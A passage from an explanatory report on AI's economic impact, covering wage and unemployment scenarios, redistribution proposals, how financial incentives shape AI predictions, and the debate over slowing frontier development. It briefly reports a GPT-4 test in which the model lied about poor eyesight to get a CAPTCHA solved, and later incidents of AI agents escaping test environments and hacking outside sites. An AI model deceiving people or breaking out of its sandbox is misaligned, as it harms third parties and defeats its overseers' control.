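| Effectiveness of job search outside one's own group, compared with inside it | 17% | 8% | 4% |

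Multiplying the first two rows shows that 4 percent of the economy's work is done with AI in the modest scenario, 12 percent in the substantial one and 30 percent in the extreme one. Workers whom AI only assists keep their tasks and do them faster, but tasks that AI does alone move from workers to capital. Firms then need fewer cognitive workers, some of whom have to find other kinds of jobs.

That happens slowly, for the reason in the last row. In normal times, about one in seven people who find a job moves from one group to the other. Korinek and colleagues expect such moves to become harder when many people attempt them at once. They also assume that cognitive wages fall gradually, each year closing half the remaining gap to the level that would keep everyone employed, with firms laying people off in the meantime.

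| Result in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Wages of cognitive workers, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages of other workers, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, all workers (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
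| Unemployment, cognitive workers (2.9% without AI) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Total pay, compared with no AI | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Capital income, compared with no AI | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers. Even in the substantial scenario, it falls by four percentage points in four years, with the difference going to capital. That is nearly as much as it fell in the four decades after 1980. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* reports that the US labour share hit a record low of 53 percent in the second quarter of 2026. That figure comes from a different measure, so it does not mean the economy is already on the path to the extreme scenario.

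### Why output can rise by a third while total pay stays the same

In the extreme scenario total pay is almost exactly what it would have been without AI. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* puts GDP at $44.4 trillion in 2030, in 2025 prices, which implies about $33.5 trillion without AI:

Without AI: 60% of $33.5 trillion ≈ $20.1 trillion in pay

Extreme scenario: 45.2% of $44.4 trillion ≈ $20.1 trillion in pay

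The extra $10.9 trillion all goes to the owners of capital. The richest tenth of US households owned 71 percent of the country's wealth in 2023, so they would probably receive most of the gain.

Automation moves income this quickly because the whole wage for a task goes to capital, however little the firm saves. If a clerk does a task for $100 and a machine does it for $90, the economy gains $10 while workers lose $100. Workers as a whole can still gain if the saving is large, since a richer economy needs more of the work that only people can do. In the extreme scenario, these two effects almost exactly cancel out across all workers. Cognitive workers lose 31 percent of their total pay, because wages are lower and there are a fifth fewer jobs, while other workers gain nearly the same amount.

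Korinek and colleagues calculate that paying cognitive workers about 9 percent of GDP a year, close to the combined cost of Social Security and Medicare, would restore their lost income and still leave everyone else more than 20 percent better off. They add that no country has made transfers of that size in response to a new technology, and that American regions hurt by Chinese imports mostly received no such help.

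How the gains are divided depends heavily on how quickly the economy can add machines. If investors can supply as many as firms want at an unchanged return, the average wage in the extreme scenario is 30 percent higher than without AI. If they can add few, owners charge more for the machines they have, and the average wage is 9 percent lower than without AI. Korinek and colleagues also tried a worse combination, in which AI raises productivity only as much as in the substantial scenario but replaces workers to the same extent as in the extreme one, and machines are hard to add. GDP rises by 7 percent, total pay falls, and compensating cognitive workers would take 84 percent of the gain.

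### What the scenarios leave out

The most important omission is robots. Builders and cooks gain a third in the extreme scenario because nothing can replace them while the economy around them grows. Capable robots would reduce or reverse that gain. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely for this reason.

They also leave out recessions, financial crises, catastrophic risks and government responses. Displaced workers do not spend less in the model, so layoffs in one industry cannot cause layoffs in another. A programmer who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage, which understates the cost of switching. The cognitive group is also so broad that it includes nurses and schoolteachers, although Anthropic's web version gives nursing as an example of a job that displaced office workers might move into.

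Outside economists, including Acemoglu and Moll, commented on a draft, but the company did not ask them to endorse the results. Some doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all. Some thought the extreme scenario was better understood as a thought experiment, while others thought the paper underestimated how much AI could speed up research.

Anthropic sells the technology the paper describes, and a scenario with growth of 15 percent a year makes that technology look valuable. The same scenario leaves nearly one in five cognitive workers unemployed, which would not appeal to office staff. Korinek and colleagues give no probabilities, so the paper is best used to see what follows from a given set of assumptions. They expect the scenarios to diverge mostly after 2027.

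### Would wages rise or collapse after AGI?

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, look further ahead, to machines that can do everything people do. They order tasks from easy to hard and assume that machines take them over in that order. Automation raises wages by making the economy more productive, but lowers them by crowding workers into the remaining tasks. Building more machines raises wages because it makes human labor scarcer relative to machines. Whether wages rise therefore depends on how fast automation spreads compared with how fast investment adds machines.

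With the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5, as in their simulations, and the number of workers fixed, the wage is:

wage = A × (1 − Φ)² ÷ (Φ² ÷ K + (1 − Φ)²)²

Korinek and Suh start with machines that can do 60.8 percent of tasks, a machine stock of 4.6 and a general technology level of 0.5, which gives a wage of 1.40. If machines can do 70 percent of tasks, the stock has to grow to 1.2 times its original size to stop wages from falling. At 90 percent it has to be 3.5 times as large, and at 95 percent 7 times.

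At 100 percent, no number of machines is enough. A worker is then worth exactly as much as a unit of machinery, and the wage falls to 0.5, about a third of its starting level. Cunningham's summary gives a larger fall of 85 percent, perhaps because he compared the final wage with wages that would otherwise have kept rising.

The timing differs across their four simulations:

- If machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, wages and output both grow at about 2 percent a year indefinitely.
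- If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly at first and collapse before full automation.
- If machines can do everything within five years, wages collapse after about three.
- If AI quickly takes over many tasks but some remain hard to automate, wages collapse and begin to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

The cheaper goods that accelerationists predict would not prevent the fall in wages in this model, because Korinek and Suh already measure wages by what they can buy. Better technology might reverse it. The wage of 0.5 equals A, the model's level of technology, so if AI also speeds up research, wages rise with A. For wages to return to 1.40, technology would have to become 2.8 times as productive, which would take about 11 years at 10 percent growth a year and 52 years at 2 percent. People who expect AI to transform science can therefore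 reasonably expect the collapse to be temporary, but even at the faster rate, families could go 11 years without adequate pay.

Scarce natural resources would make matters worse for workers. When Korinek and Suh assume that minerals receive 10 percent of income, wages peak after about ten years even with slow automation, and workers lose their scarcity value after 25. Society could reserve some jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and find that enough of them would keep wages growing. In *Transformative AI*, the slides for a Bank of England talk, Korinek (2026) adds overseeing AI and work that people value because a human does it, such as sport, art and personal care. Slower automation would also help workers, but the economy would forgo a growing share of output.

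### Proposals for sharing the gains

Politicians, economists and AI companies have proposed several ways to pay people who no longer earn enough from work. The last column of the table uses round figures of 340 million Americans, 270 million of them adults.

| Proposal | Who has backed or raised it | Source of the money | Rough size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public ownership of AI companies | Senator Bernie Sanders | A one-time 50 percent tax, paid in shares | $1,000 per person a year |
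| Public wealth fund | OpenAI | Partly AI companies | $100 per person a year if companies give 5 percent of their shares |
| Tax on AI use | Anthropic, as one option for a severe crisis | A levy on AI companies' revenue or on the amount of text their models process | $90 per person a year at 10 percent of current revenue |
| Basic income of $1,000 a month | Amodei supports the idea if job losses last, without naming an amount | Taxes on AI companies or capital gains | $3.2 trillion a year in total |
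| "Universal high income" | Musk | Unclear | $16 trillion a year in total at $60,000 per adult |

Sanders argues that AI rests on the collective knowledge of humanity, so the public should own part of it. His bill of June 2026, described in Sen. Bernie Sanders's office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, would take the shares once and put them into a national fund. It would apply to AI companies with annual sales above $200 million, according to Fortune (2026). A seven-person commission could use the fund's votes to block corporate decisions, Newsday reports. The payment is simple to work out:

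$7 trillion × 5% ÷ 340 million people ≈ $1,030 a year

The 5 percent payout is doubtful. The fund could not sell its shares, and Sanders expects the money to come from dividends, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*. Large US companies typically pay dividends of only 1 to 2 percent of their share price, and fast-growing ones often pay none. At 1 percent, each person would get about $200. The fund's $7 trillion value could also fall if investors feared a second levy.

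OpenAI published a gentler version in April 2026. AI companies would help start a national fund that invests in AI and in businesses adopting it, and citizens would receive the returns directly. The Next Web (2026) compares it to Alaska's Permanent Fund, which makes yearly payments to the state's residents. OpenAI also suggested a four-day week without a pay cut. Altman later floated giving 5 percent of OpenAI to such a fund if its competitors did the same, according to a Financial Times report quoted in the blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*. The post calls that far too little if AI does as much damage to jobs as its makers predict. At Sanders's valuation, 5 percent would be worth $0.7 trillion, and the $100 in the table is based on that figure.

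In a framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) ties its proposals to the unemployment rate. At around 5 percent, it recommends investment accounts for every American, which could hold shares in AI companies, and wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a worse job. At around 10 percent, it adds longer unemployment benefits and rules to slow how fast firms replace workers. If unemployment exceeds historical peaks, the options listed include a higher capital gains tax, levies on AI use, basic income and wealth funds, but Anthropic says it is not yet ready to advocate specific policies. That caution is awkward because unemployment in the extreme scenario reaches 11.9 percent by 2030, above any annual rate since the Second World War. Evidence on wage insurance is mixed, with good results in the United States and weaker ones in Canada and Germany.

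The most far-reaching proposal is Musk's "universal high income," his phrase for a future in which AI and robots produce enough for everyone to live well without working. Whether it is affordable depends on growth. Paying each adult $60,000 a year would take more than a third of GDP in Anthropic's extreme scenario, but less than 4 percent if the economy grew by 30 percent a year for a decade, to about $441 trillion. The plan suits an economy that has already met the most optimistic forecasts, and it offers little to people who lose their jobs before then.

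Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate, argue that governments should steer innovation towards tools that raise the pay of the lowest earners, as well as compensating people afterwards, because taxes and transfers have costs of their own. They find that steering works less well as labour becomes less important to the economy.

### What a 10 percent tax on capital would pay

Suppose Congress added a 10 percent tax on all capital income and divided the money equally. Part of capital income only replaces worn-out equipment, so it makes sense to subtract that first. For the extreme scenario in 2030, using the rate of wear that Korinek and colleagues assume:

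Capital income: 54.8% of $44.4 trillion ≈ $24.3 trillion

After replacing worn-out equipment: $24.3 trillion − $9.1 trillion = $15.2 trillion

Payment: 10% of $15.2 trillion ÷ 340 million people ≈ $4,500 each

The same tax would pay about $2,700 in the substantial scenario, $2,300 in the modest one and $2,200 without any AI. About half of the $4,500 therefore comes from AI, and the rest comes from an ordinary wealth tax that Congress could levy today. Equal payments also divide the money among many people. Restoring the income of cognitive workers alone would take about $3.9 trillion a year, or a 26 percent tax on the same base with all the revenue going to them.

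These figures are too high if the tax discourages investment. In the model, cutting annual returns by one percentage point eventually shrinks the capital stock by about a quarter. A 10 percent tax on a return of 8.3 percent lowers it by 0.8 points, so the stock could shrink by up to a fifth. The actual fall would be smaller because returns rise as machines become scarcer, but workers would still have fewer machines to work with.

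Leaving the tax system unchanged would also reduce the share of a growing economy that the government collects, just as more people need support. The United States taxes income from work more heavily than income from capital, so the government's share falls as income moves from workers to owners.

### Countries without AI companies

Nearly all of these plans would pay Americans. If a US company replaces American staff with AI, Congress can tax the company and compensate the staff. If it replaces contractors in India or the Philippines, the jobs are lost there and the profits go to the US.

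Suppose a US firm pays a call-centre contractor in Manila $20,000 a year for each agent, and the contractor pays the agent $8,000. An AI company then does the same work for $5,000. The US firm saves $15,000 and the AI company earns $5,000. The Philippines loses $20,000 in exports, including the agent's wage, the contractor's local spending and the tax on both. Some agents would find other work, but the country would still lose foreign earnings it needs to pay for imports such as fuel.

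Poorer countries rely on low wages to attract this kind of business, and they lose that advantage once machines cost less than workers. This is why Korinek calls the challenge "most severe for global income distribution" in his slides. Anthropic notes that only 52 percent of the world's population has any social protection, so many governments could not send payments quickly even if they had the money.

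Countries without their own AI companies would also gain something, because they could still use AI. Good medical or legal advice is worth most where doctors and lawyers are scarce. Countries where few people do office work also have fewer such jobs to lose. Some countries would profit as suppliers, as Taiwan and South Korea already do by selling chips. In Korinek and Suh's model, the owners of scarce minerals gain as output grows.

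Ownership could spread the gains further. According to Fortune, 67 countries have sovereign wealth funds, and a fund in Norway or the United Arab Emirates can buy shares in American AI companies without help from the US government. Poor countries have much less to invest and would have to depend on transfers from richer ones. In recent years, rich countries have given only about a third of a percent of their national income in aid. Korinek and colleagues think it would take 9 percent of GDP to compensate cognitive workers in the United States alone.

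## How do money, publicity and reputation shape the claims?

Governments that plan for any of these outcomes have to rely on predictions, and many of the people who make them profit when others believe them. Companies need investors and customers, campaigners need donors, and critics need readers. These interests affect which claims people hear and how strongly the claims are worded.

### How promises attract money

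Sociologists of expectations study how predictions about a technology affect people before anyone knows whether the predictions are true. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, call this looking at the future instead of into it. Their main case was xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs in people. Researchers in such a field may have nothing to sell for years, so they need promises to keep their funding and to persuade others to work on the same problem. When the promises fail, the whole profession can lose credibility.

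Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, argued that promises turn into requirements for the people who make them. Once a laboratory has won money by saying something is possible, its backers expect progress towards it. Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, describe how this process repeats, with each round making the promise more specific and sometimes bringing the technology closer to fulfilling it. They also describe a cycle of hype and disappointment, in which expectations grow, collapse suddenly and then often grow again.

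Competition pressures companies to match each other's claims. If one company says it will automate research by 2028, investors will ask its rivals when they will do the same. Brown and Michael note that fiercer competition pushes companies to make claims about an ever more distant future. Van Lente gives the example of the worldwide race to develop high-definition television.

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) applies these ideas to essays by the heads of AI companies. The essays combine a vision of a transformed civilisation with specific technical claims that help make the vision believable. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that promises about AGI are set in a future so distant and vague that nobody can check them, which lets companies keep attracting money for longer than ordinary hype would. That is a fair criticism of Altman's prediction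 that intelligence and energy will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, but AI companies also make promises with dates.

### One cycle at OpenAI

In August 2025 Altman admitted that OpenAI had "totally screwed up" the launch of GPT-5 and predicted that the company would spend trillions of dollars on data centres, as Roytburg (2025) reported in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*. On 28 October he said it was "plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*.

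OpenAI presented the goals together with a plan for $1.4 trillion of computing power, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. It had also just become a public benefit corporation, which made it easier to raise capital, as Shah (2025) noted in *OpenAI will have 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028, Sam Altman*. Altman called the two goals the "core thrust" of the company's research programme, so staff were already required to work towards what investors heard as a promise.

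On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human work, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). The median researcher who used coding agents ran up more than $600 a day at customer prices, or about $150,000 over a 250-day working year.

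eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Eight hours on a failed experiment would count as much as eight hours on a useful one. Agents rarely did high-level planning, which is the skill that the 2028 goal requires, because OpenAI wants that system to set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026).

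OpenAI therefore kept a modest version of its promise on time. "Intern-level" could have meant several things, and OpenAI both chose the definition and judged the result. Brown and Michael observed that people often redefine earlier expectations to fit what happened, which is a good reason to ask OpenAI now how it will test the 2028 researcher.

At a developer conference on 29 September, Altman said "We now have an AI research intern", as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘We now have an AI research intern’*. Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 a week earlier to counter OpenAI's momentum, although Amodei was asking the whole industry to slow the release of new capabilities, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026).

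### Who gains from which claims

| Party | A claim that pays | What it brings in |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of AI companies | AGI is close, and our company can handle it | Investment, staff and customers |
| Chip makers | Everyone will need far more computing power | Orders |
| Investors | The companies we own will be worth much more | A higher price when they sell |
| Journalists | Something astonishing or frightening has just happened | Readers |
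| Consultants | Firms that wait will fall behind | Fees |
| Safety groups | The danger is great and near | Donations and political influence |
| Professional sceptics | The industry is fooling everyone | Book sales, readers and speaking fees |

The companies that sell chips and cloud services to AI developers often invest in them too. In late 2025 Microsoft and Nvidia were expected to invest more than $15 billion in Anthropic between them, while Anthropic committed tens of billions of dollars to Microsoft's cloud service, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025). If a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI company that spends the money renting computers full of that maker's chips, the chip maker's sales rise, and the value of its stake may rise too, before the AI company's own customers have paid for anything. Such sales are real, but they are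 weaker evidence of demand than sales to a buyer the chip maker hasn't funded.

Investors can also profit from a promise that never comes true if they sell their shares at a higher price before doubts set in. Belsunces Gonçalves considers such speculation by venture capitalists, who fund young companies, to be the main source of deep hype.

Journalists have reasons to publish stories about both miracles and disasters. *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention* (Audétat, 2022) examines why pessimistic stories about AI have done so well in the media. Speed can also lead to errors. The Korea Times reported that Anthropic planned to spend $518 billion in the coming year, more than 100 times its 2025 revenue. But the sum covers about a decade, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*.

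Consultants can sell advice both when excitement about a technology is rising and when it is falling. The consultancy Gartner popularised the "hype cycle", a curve on which excitement about a technology peaks, collapses and recovers. Belsunces Gonçalves notes that researchers have criticised the curve as inaccurate and simplistic.

Safety groups depend on donors, some of whom are technology investors. An essay from the LPE Project, which calls the AI bubble a greater threat than the apocalypse, stresses that the billionaire Peter Thiel financed Eliezer Yudkowsky's research institute. This funding does not show that Thiel bought Yudkowsky's opinions. The essay also notes that Yudkowsky supports a moratorium on building data centres, which technology investors have little reason to want.

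Sceptics also have things to sell. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, whom KQED featured in an episode on the "AI hype machine", wrote a book called *The AI Con*. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, says academic critics chase fashionable new technologies and neglect the ones that already harm people, according to the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*.

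### Does alarm advertise AI?

Vinsel calls criticism that feeds on hype "criti-hype", and Vice applied the term to warnings about AI. A critic who warns that AI will soon replace every lawyer has accepted the seller's claim that it can. The warning may frighten lawyers, but it also promotes the product to the people who pay them.

Several critics accuse AI companies of using this effect on purpose. Bender described their warnings as a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" that distracts from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers, according to the Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, argues that the tobacco industry played down known harms by calling for more research, whereas AI executives talk about future catastrophes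 to distract politicians from present problems such as discrimination and deepfakes. He cites Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, who adopted the language of existential risk in September 2023 and pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act a few months later. The timing fits his theory but does not show that one led to the other. Others suspect that companies call for pacing to protect their own lead.

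The computer scientist Cal Newport uses the term "doom trolling" for AI companies' warnings about the dangers of their own technology. His *Dear AI Companies* responds to a June 2026 Anthropic report about AI that improves itself beyond human control. He compares the report to Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might burst into flames and that it could do nothing about the problem while less cautious carmakers existed. He argues that the companies either believe their warnings and should stop at once, or don't believe them and are frightening millions of people for money.

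Newport leaves out a third possibility, which several company leaders say is their position. They may believe the warnings and also believe that stopping alone would only give the lead to someone less careful. That belief is convenient for them but could still be correct. Ford's case differs because Ford could end the danger by recalling its trucks, while an AI company cannot recall its competitors' models.

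The theory that alarm is advertising also fails to explain the many people who warn without gaining from sales. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak more freely (Fortune, 2023). Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and gave up his Anthropic shares weeks before they could have made him rich, according to Forlini's *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (2026). Christiano, who had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and become safe, now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). The worry is also older than Anthropic, since he and Amodei co-wrote an influential paper on AI safety in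 2016, about five years before the company existed.

People without shares can still have something at stake. Coxon's post drew over 150 million views, and Christiano joined OpenAI's nonprofit board as he gave his warning. Forlini also criticised Coxon for offering no documents, incidents or names that a regulator could act on. Coxon's resignation is good evidence that he is sincere, but it doesn't show which project to stop.

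Fear also doesn't seem to work especially well as publicity. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Many people read this as "fear marketing" before the share sale, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), but it also strengthened support in Washington for limits on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders had already proposed a ban on superintelligence and was calling senators to a briefing on AI's dangers. A reputation for safety is easier to market. Amodei told Fortune in late 2025 that businesses want models they can understand and control, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). Companies probably do benefit when frightening stories make their models look powerful, but the warnings are too damaging to the companies and too widespread for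 marketing to explain them all.

### Two claims that did not hold up

In 2023, OpenAI's document on GPT-4's abilities and risks described a test in which the model got a freelance worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, by pretending to have poor eyesight. The historian Yuval Noah Harari and others retold the story as a sign of what AI might do by itself. Quanta Magazine (2026) explains that OpenAI's account left out the prompts and interventions of the people running the test. The model did produce the lie, but given those interventions, the episode does not show an AI system forming a plan and carrying it out alone. The A-Lab's researchers also had to reduce their claim, from 41 new compounds to 36.

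Newport's comparison with Ford was a confident claim in the opposite direction. He treated the fear that coding agents might escape human control as absurd, and assured readers "as a computer scientist" that companies could build very useful AI products without fear of moving towards massive harm. Three months later, OpenAI was dealing with the consequences of its models escaping a test environment and hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Another group of its agents had taken over part of a German coding site. Anthropic's models had also broken out of a test and hacked outside organisations, according to Engadget. OpenAI paused some of its training while it improved security.

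These incidents refute the comparison, because the product had done, on a small scale, what Newport thought it was absurd to worry about. They do not show that AI will cause mass deaths, and his charge that the companies are hypocritical does not depend on them.

### What share prices can reveal

When Anthropic began preparing to sell shares to the public in December 2025, a private funding round valued it at about $300 billion, and it expected sales to reach a yearly rate of about $26 billion in 2026. It sold the shares on 19 November 2026 at $83 each, raising about $81 billion. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* that the price rose 17 percent on the first day, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. The shares fell below $83 within a week but were about 45 percent above that price by 4 December.

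Anthropic's sales have grown much faster than it promised, reaching $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of $68 billion a year. The Korea Times notes that nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue came from two customers, so losing one could hurt badly. The company lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, but The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* explains that $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge. Some investors held rights convertible into shares, which became more valuable as the company's value rose. Accounting rules required Anthropic to record that increase as a loss, although it had paid out nothing. Running the business cost $693 million more than it earned.

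Its spending commitments are the clearest example of money creating pressure to deliver.

| Source of the estimate | Amount | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters, September 2026 | At least $518 billion | About ten years of spending, about 80 percent of it payable whether or not Anthropic uses the computers |
| MarketWatch and *The New York Times*, October 2026 | Up to $807 billion | Also counts deals that depend on conditions |
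| Anthropic's filing, November 2026 | About $895 billion | Future commitments, mostly for computing |

Even the smallest estimate comes to about $52 billion a year over ten years. Anthropic would have to maintain most of its current sales for a decade just to pay for computing, before any other costs. Outside shareholders have less power to add to this pressure because the seven founders together control 50.1 percent of the votes on important matters, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings*.

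Other AI shares fell in the same months. The Nasdaq Composite, a US index with many technology companies, dropped 5.5 percent on 5 November, to about 12 percent below its October record. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November. In those two months AI also proved the Riemann hypothesis, so share prices can fall while AI's abilities improve.

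A share price reflects the profits that investors expect from a company, averaged over the possible outcomes. A valuation of $1.75 trillion could mean that investors are certain the company will be an ordinary success worth that much, or that they see a 10 percent chance it will be worth $17.5 trillion and a 90 percent chance it will be worth nothing. The price is the same in both cases, so one cannot infer from it how likely investors think AGI is.

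AGI could also arrive without making shareholders rich. If several companies built it at once, competition might pass most of the gain to customers, and a government might tax or take over the rest. High share prices could also come from sales of good programming tools, without AGI. Still, the prices show that investors with their own money at risk expect large profits from AI, and the drop in autumn shows how quickly they can change their minds.

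Long-term interest rates are a more direct sign of what investors expect. People who expect to be much richer, or to have died, within ten years have less reason to save, so they should lend less and inflation-adjusted rates should rise. The economist Basil Halperin and two co-authors made this argument in 2023. But rates also rise for other reasons, such as heavy government borrowing.

### Why a motive does not refute a claim

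Someone who profits from a claim may still be right. Their motive matters when people have to take their word for it. Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. The announcement was excellent publicity for the company, but the proof holds, and anyone can confirm that by running the software that checks it.

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much it matters. Suppose a claim has a 20 percent chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4. A company that profits from the claim might make it 90 percent of the time if it is true and 75 percent of the time if it is false:

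(1 ÷ 4) × (0.90 ÷ 0.75) = 0.3, a chance of about 23 percent

An employee who loses money by making the same claim might do so 30 percent of the time if it is true and 5 percent of the time if it is false:

(1 ÷ 4) × (0.30 ÷ 0.05) = 1.5, a chance of 60 percent

The company's statement barely changes the odds, but it doesn't lower them, so it is also a mistake to treat a claim as false because a company profits from it. The employee's statement counts for more, but only if the employee is in a position to know. Coxon could report what his colleagues believed and how they worked, but he had no special knowledge of whether AI will kill people by 2030.

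Amodei wrote in August 2026 that most people think it is deceptive to promise that AI will cure cancer, and that actually curing it is what would win back their trust (quoted in Willison, 2026).

### A test for predictions

Five questions help to judge whether a prediction can earn trust. Does the prediction have a date? Could a measurement show it to be wrong? Does the forecaster state the conditions? Has the forecaster been right before? Has the forecaster disclosed any stake in being believed? The table applies these questions to OpenAI's goal for 2028 and to Acemoglu's forecast.

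| | OpenAI: an automated AI researcher | Acemoglu: AI adds 0.55 percent to US productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Date | March 2028 | Ten years from 2024 |
| Measurable | Partly: the system should set its own research questions, but OpenAI judged the last goal itself | Barely: official figures do not separate AI's share from everything else |
| Conditions | Partly: OpenAI says that development should depend on keeping human control | Yes: he published the formula and its inputs, though it leaves out most effects on science |
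| Track record | One related goal met on time, by OpenAI's own measure | Decades of research on automation, which is not the same as a record of accurate forecasts |
| Stake | Open and very large: the company needs capital for its computing plans | No interest in AI sales, but a reputation for scepticism to protect |

OpenAI's and Acemoglu's predictions both have dates, but they are hard to check for different reasons. OpenAI could make its prediction easier to check by asking outside researchers to choose the questions in advance and grade the system's work without knowing whether a person or a machine did it. Acemoglu's forecast needs a figure for total productivity growth that could prove it wrong, such as a prediction that US output per hour will grow no faster from 2024 to 2034 than its average since 1947, 2.1 percent a year. Causes other than AI would also affect that growth, but a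 boom of the size Amodei expects would clearly disprove the prediction.

MacAskill and Moll's bet on explosive growth is better than either prediction because an official statistic will settle it by a fixed date and the loser has to pay.

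## Should the most advanced AI be developed faster or slower?

Companies and governments have to decide how fast to build frontier models before anyone can check most of the predictions about them. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their training, and Anthropic asked Congress to limit the pace of the whole industry. Accelerationists think such limits would do more harm than the dangers they are meant to prevent.

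### The case for speed

The simplest argument for speed is that delay leads to more deaths and lower incomes. Its premises are that AI will cure diseases and make people much richer, that these gains will come sooner if frontier models improve sooner, and that people can't get back the years they lose. About 60 million people die each year. If AI eventually halved the death rate, postponing that by a year would result in about 30 million more deaths.

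The link between better models and earlier cures is the weakest part of this argument, because human trials take most of the time between an idea and a medicine. The argument also leaves out the lives that a delay might save. Thirty million people are about 0.4 percent of the world's population:

30 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.4%

A year's delay would therefore save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points. Hubinger, the Anthropic safety researcher, puts that chance above 10 percent within a decade. Someone who agrees with him need only believe that an extra year of safety work would remove a twenty-fifth of the risk. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1 percent should reject the delay, because even removing the entire risk would lower it by less than 0.4 points.

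Accelerationists also argue that rivals will not wait. According to The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*, President Trump telephoned Nvidia's Jensen Huang during a public event in September, dismissed the fear of an AI takeover as a "hoax" and said "Whoever wins AI wins". Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) describes an essay in which Amodei acknowledged that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. With a lead of that size, a one-year US pause could let China move ahead, while a six-week delay would use up between a tenth and a quarter of the lead.

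This is a good argument against a long pause by American companies alone, but it doesn't apply to a slowdown that China joins. Amodei wants to protect the American lead by restricting sales of advanced chips to China and stopping the theft of models, and to use some of that lead to work on safety. Those restrictions make China less likely to cooperate. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called his plan an attempt "to curb China's AI development", as Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The White House has nevertheless taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

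A further argument is that people learn to make a technology safe by using it. In 2019, when Amodei was its research director, OpenAI withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared the model would be used for spam and propaganda. It released the model about nine months later, after finding "no strong evidence of misuse". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks the best reason to keep training smarter models quickly is that people will need them for defence against other AI, for example to secure infrastructure and stop rogue agents. In the same post, which Willison (2026) quoted, he warned against letting this become an excuse for recklessness.

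Developers can learn from how people use a model when its mistakes are small and people notice them in time. GPT-2 could write misleading text, but today's models can write and run code and use other software. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had used the most capable of them, so releasing them carefully would not have prevented the hack.

### The case for slowing

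Safety advocates start from the idea that a society that slows AI down unnecessarily loses some years of progress but can speed up again later, while one that loses control of its machines may never recover. But slowing down can also do harm that is hard or impossible to undo, since people can die waiting for a cure, and a dictatorship with the best AI might be very hard to remove.

Noah Smith, an economics blogger, shares this worry even though he says he loves AI. He sees a substantial chance that it will kill most people within a decade or two by designing viruses. He wrote this in his introduction to Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, an essay from the think tank Institute for Progress.

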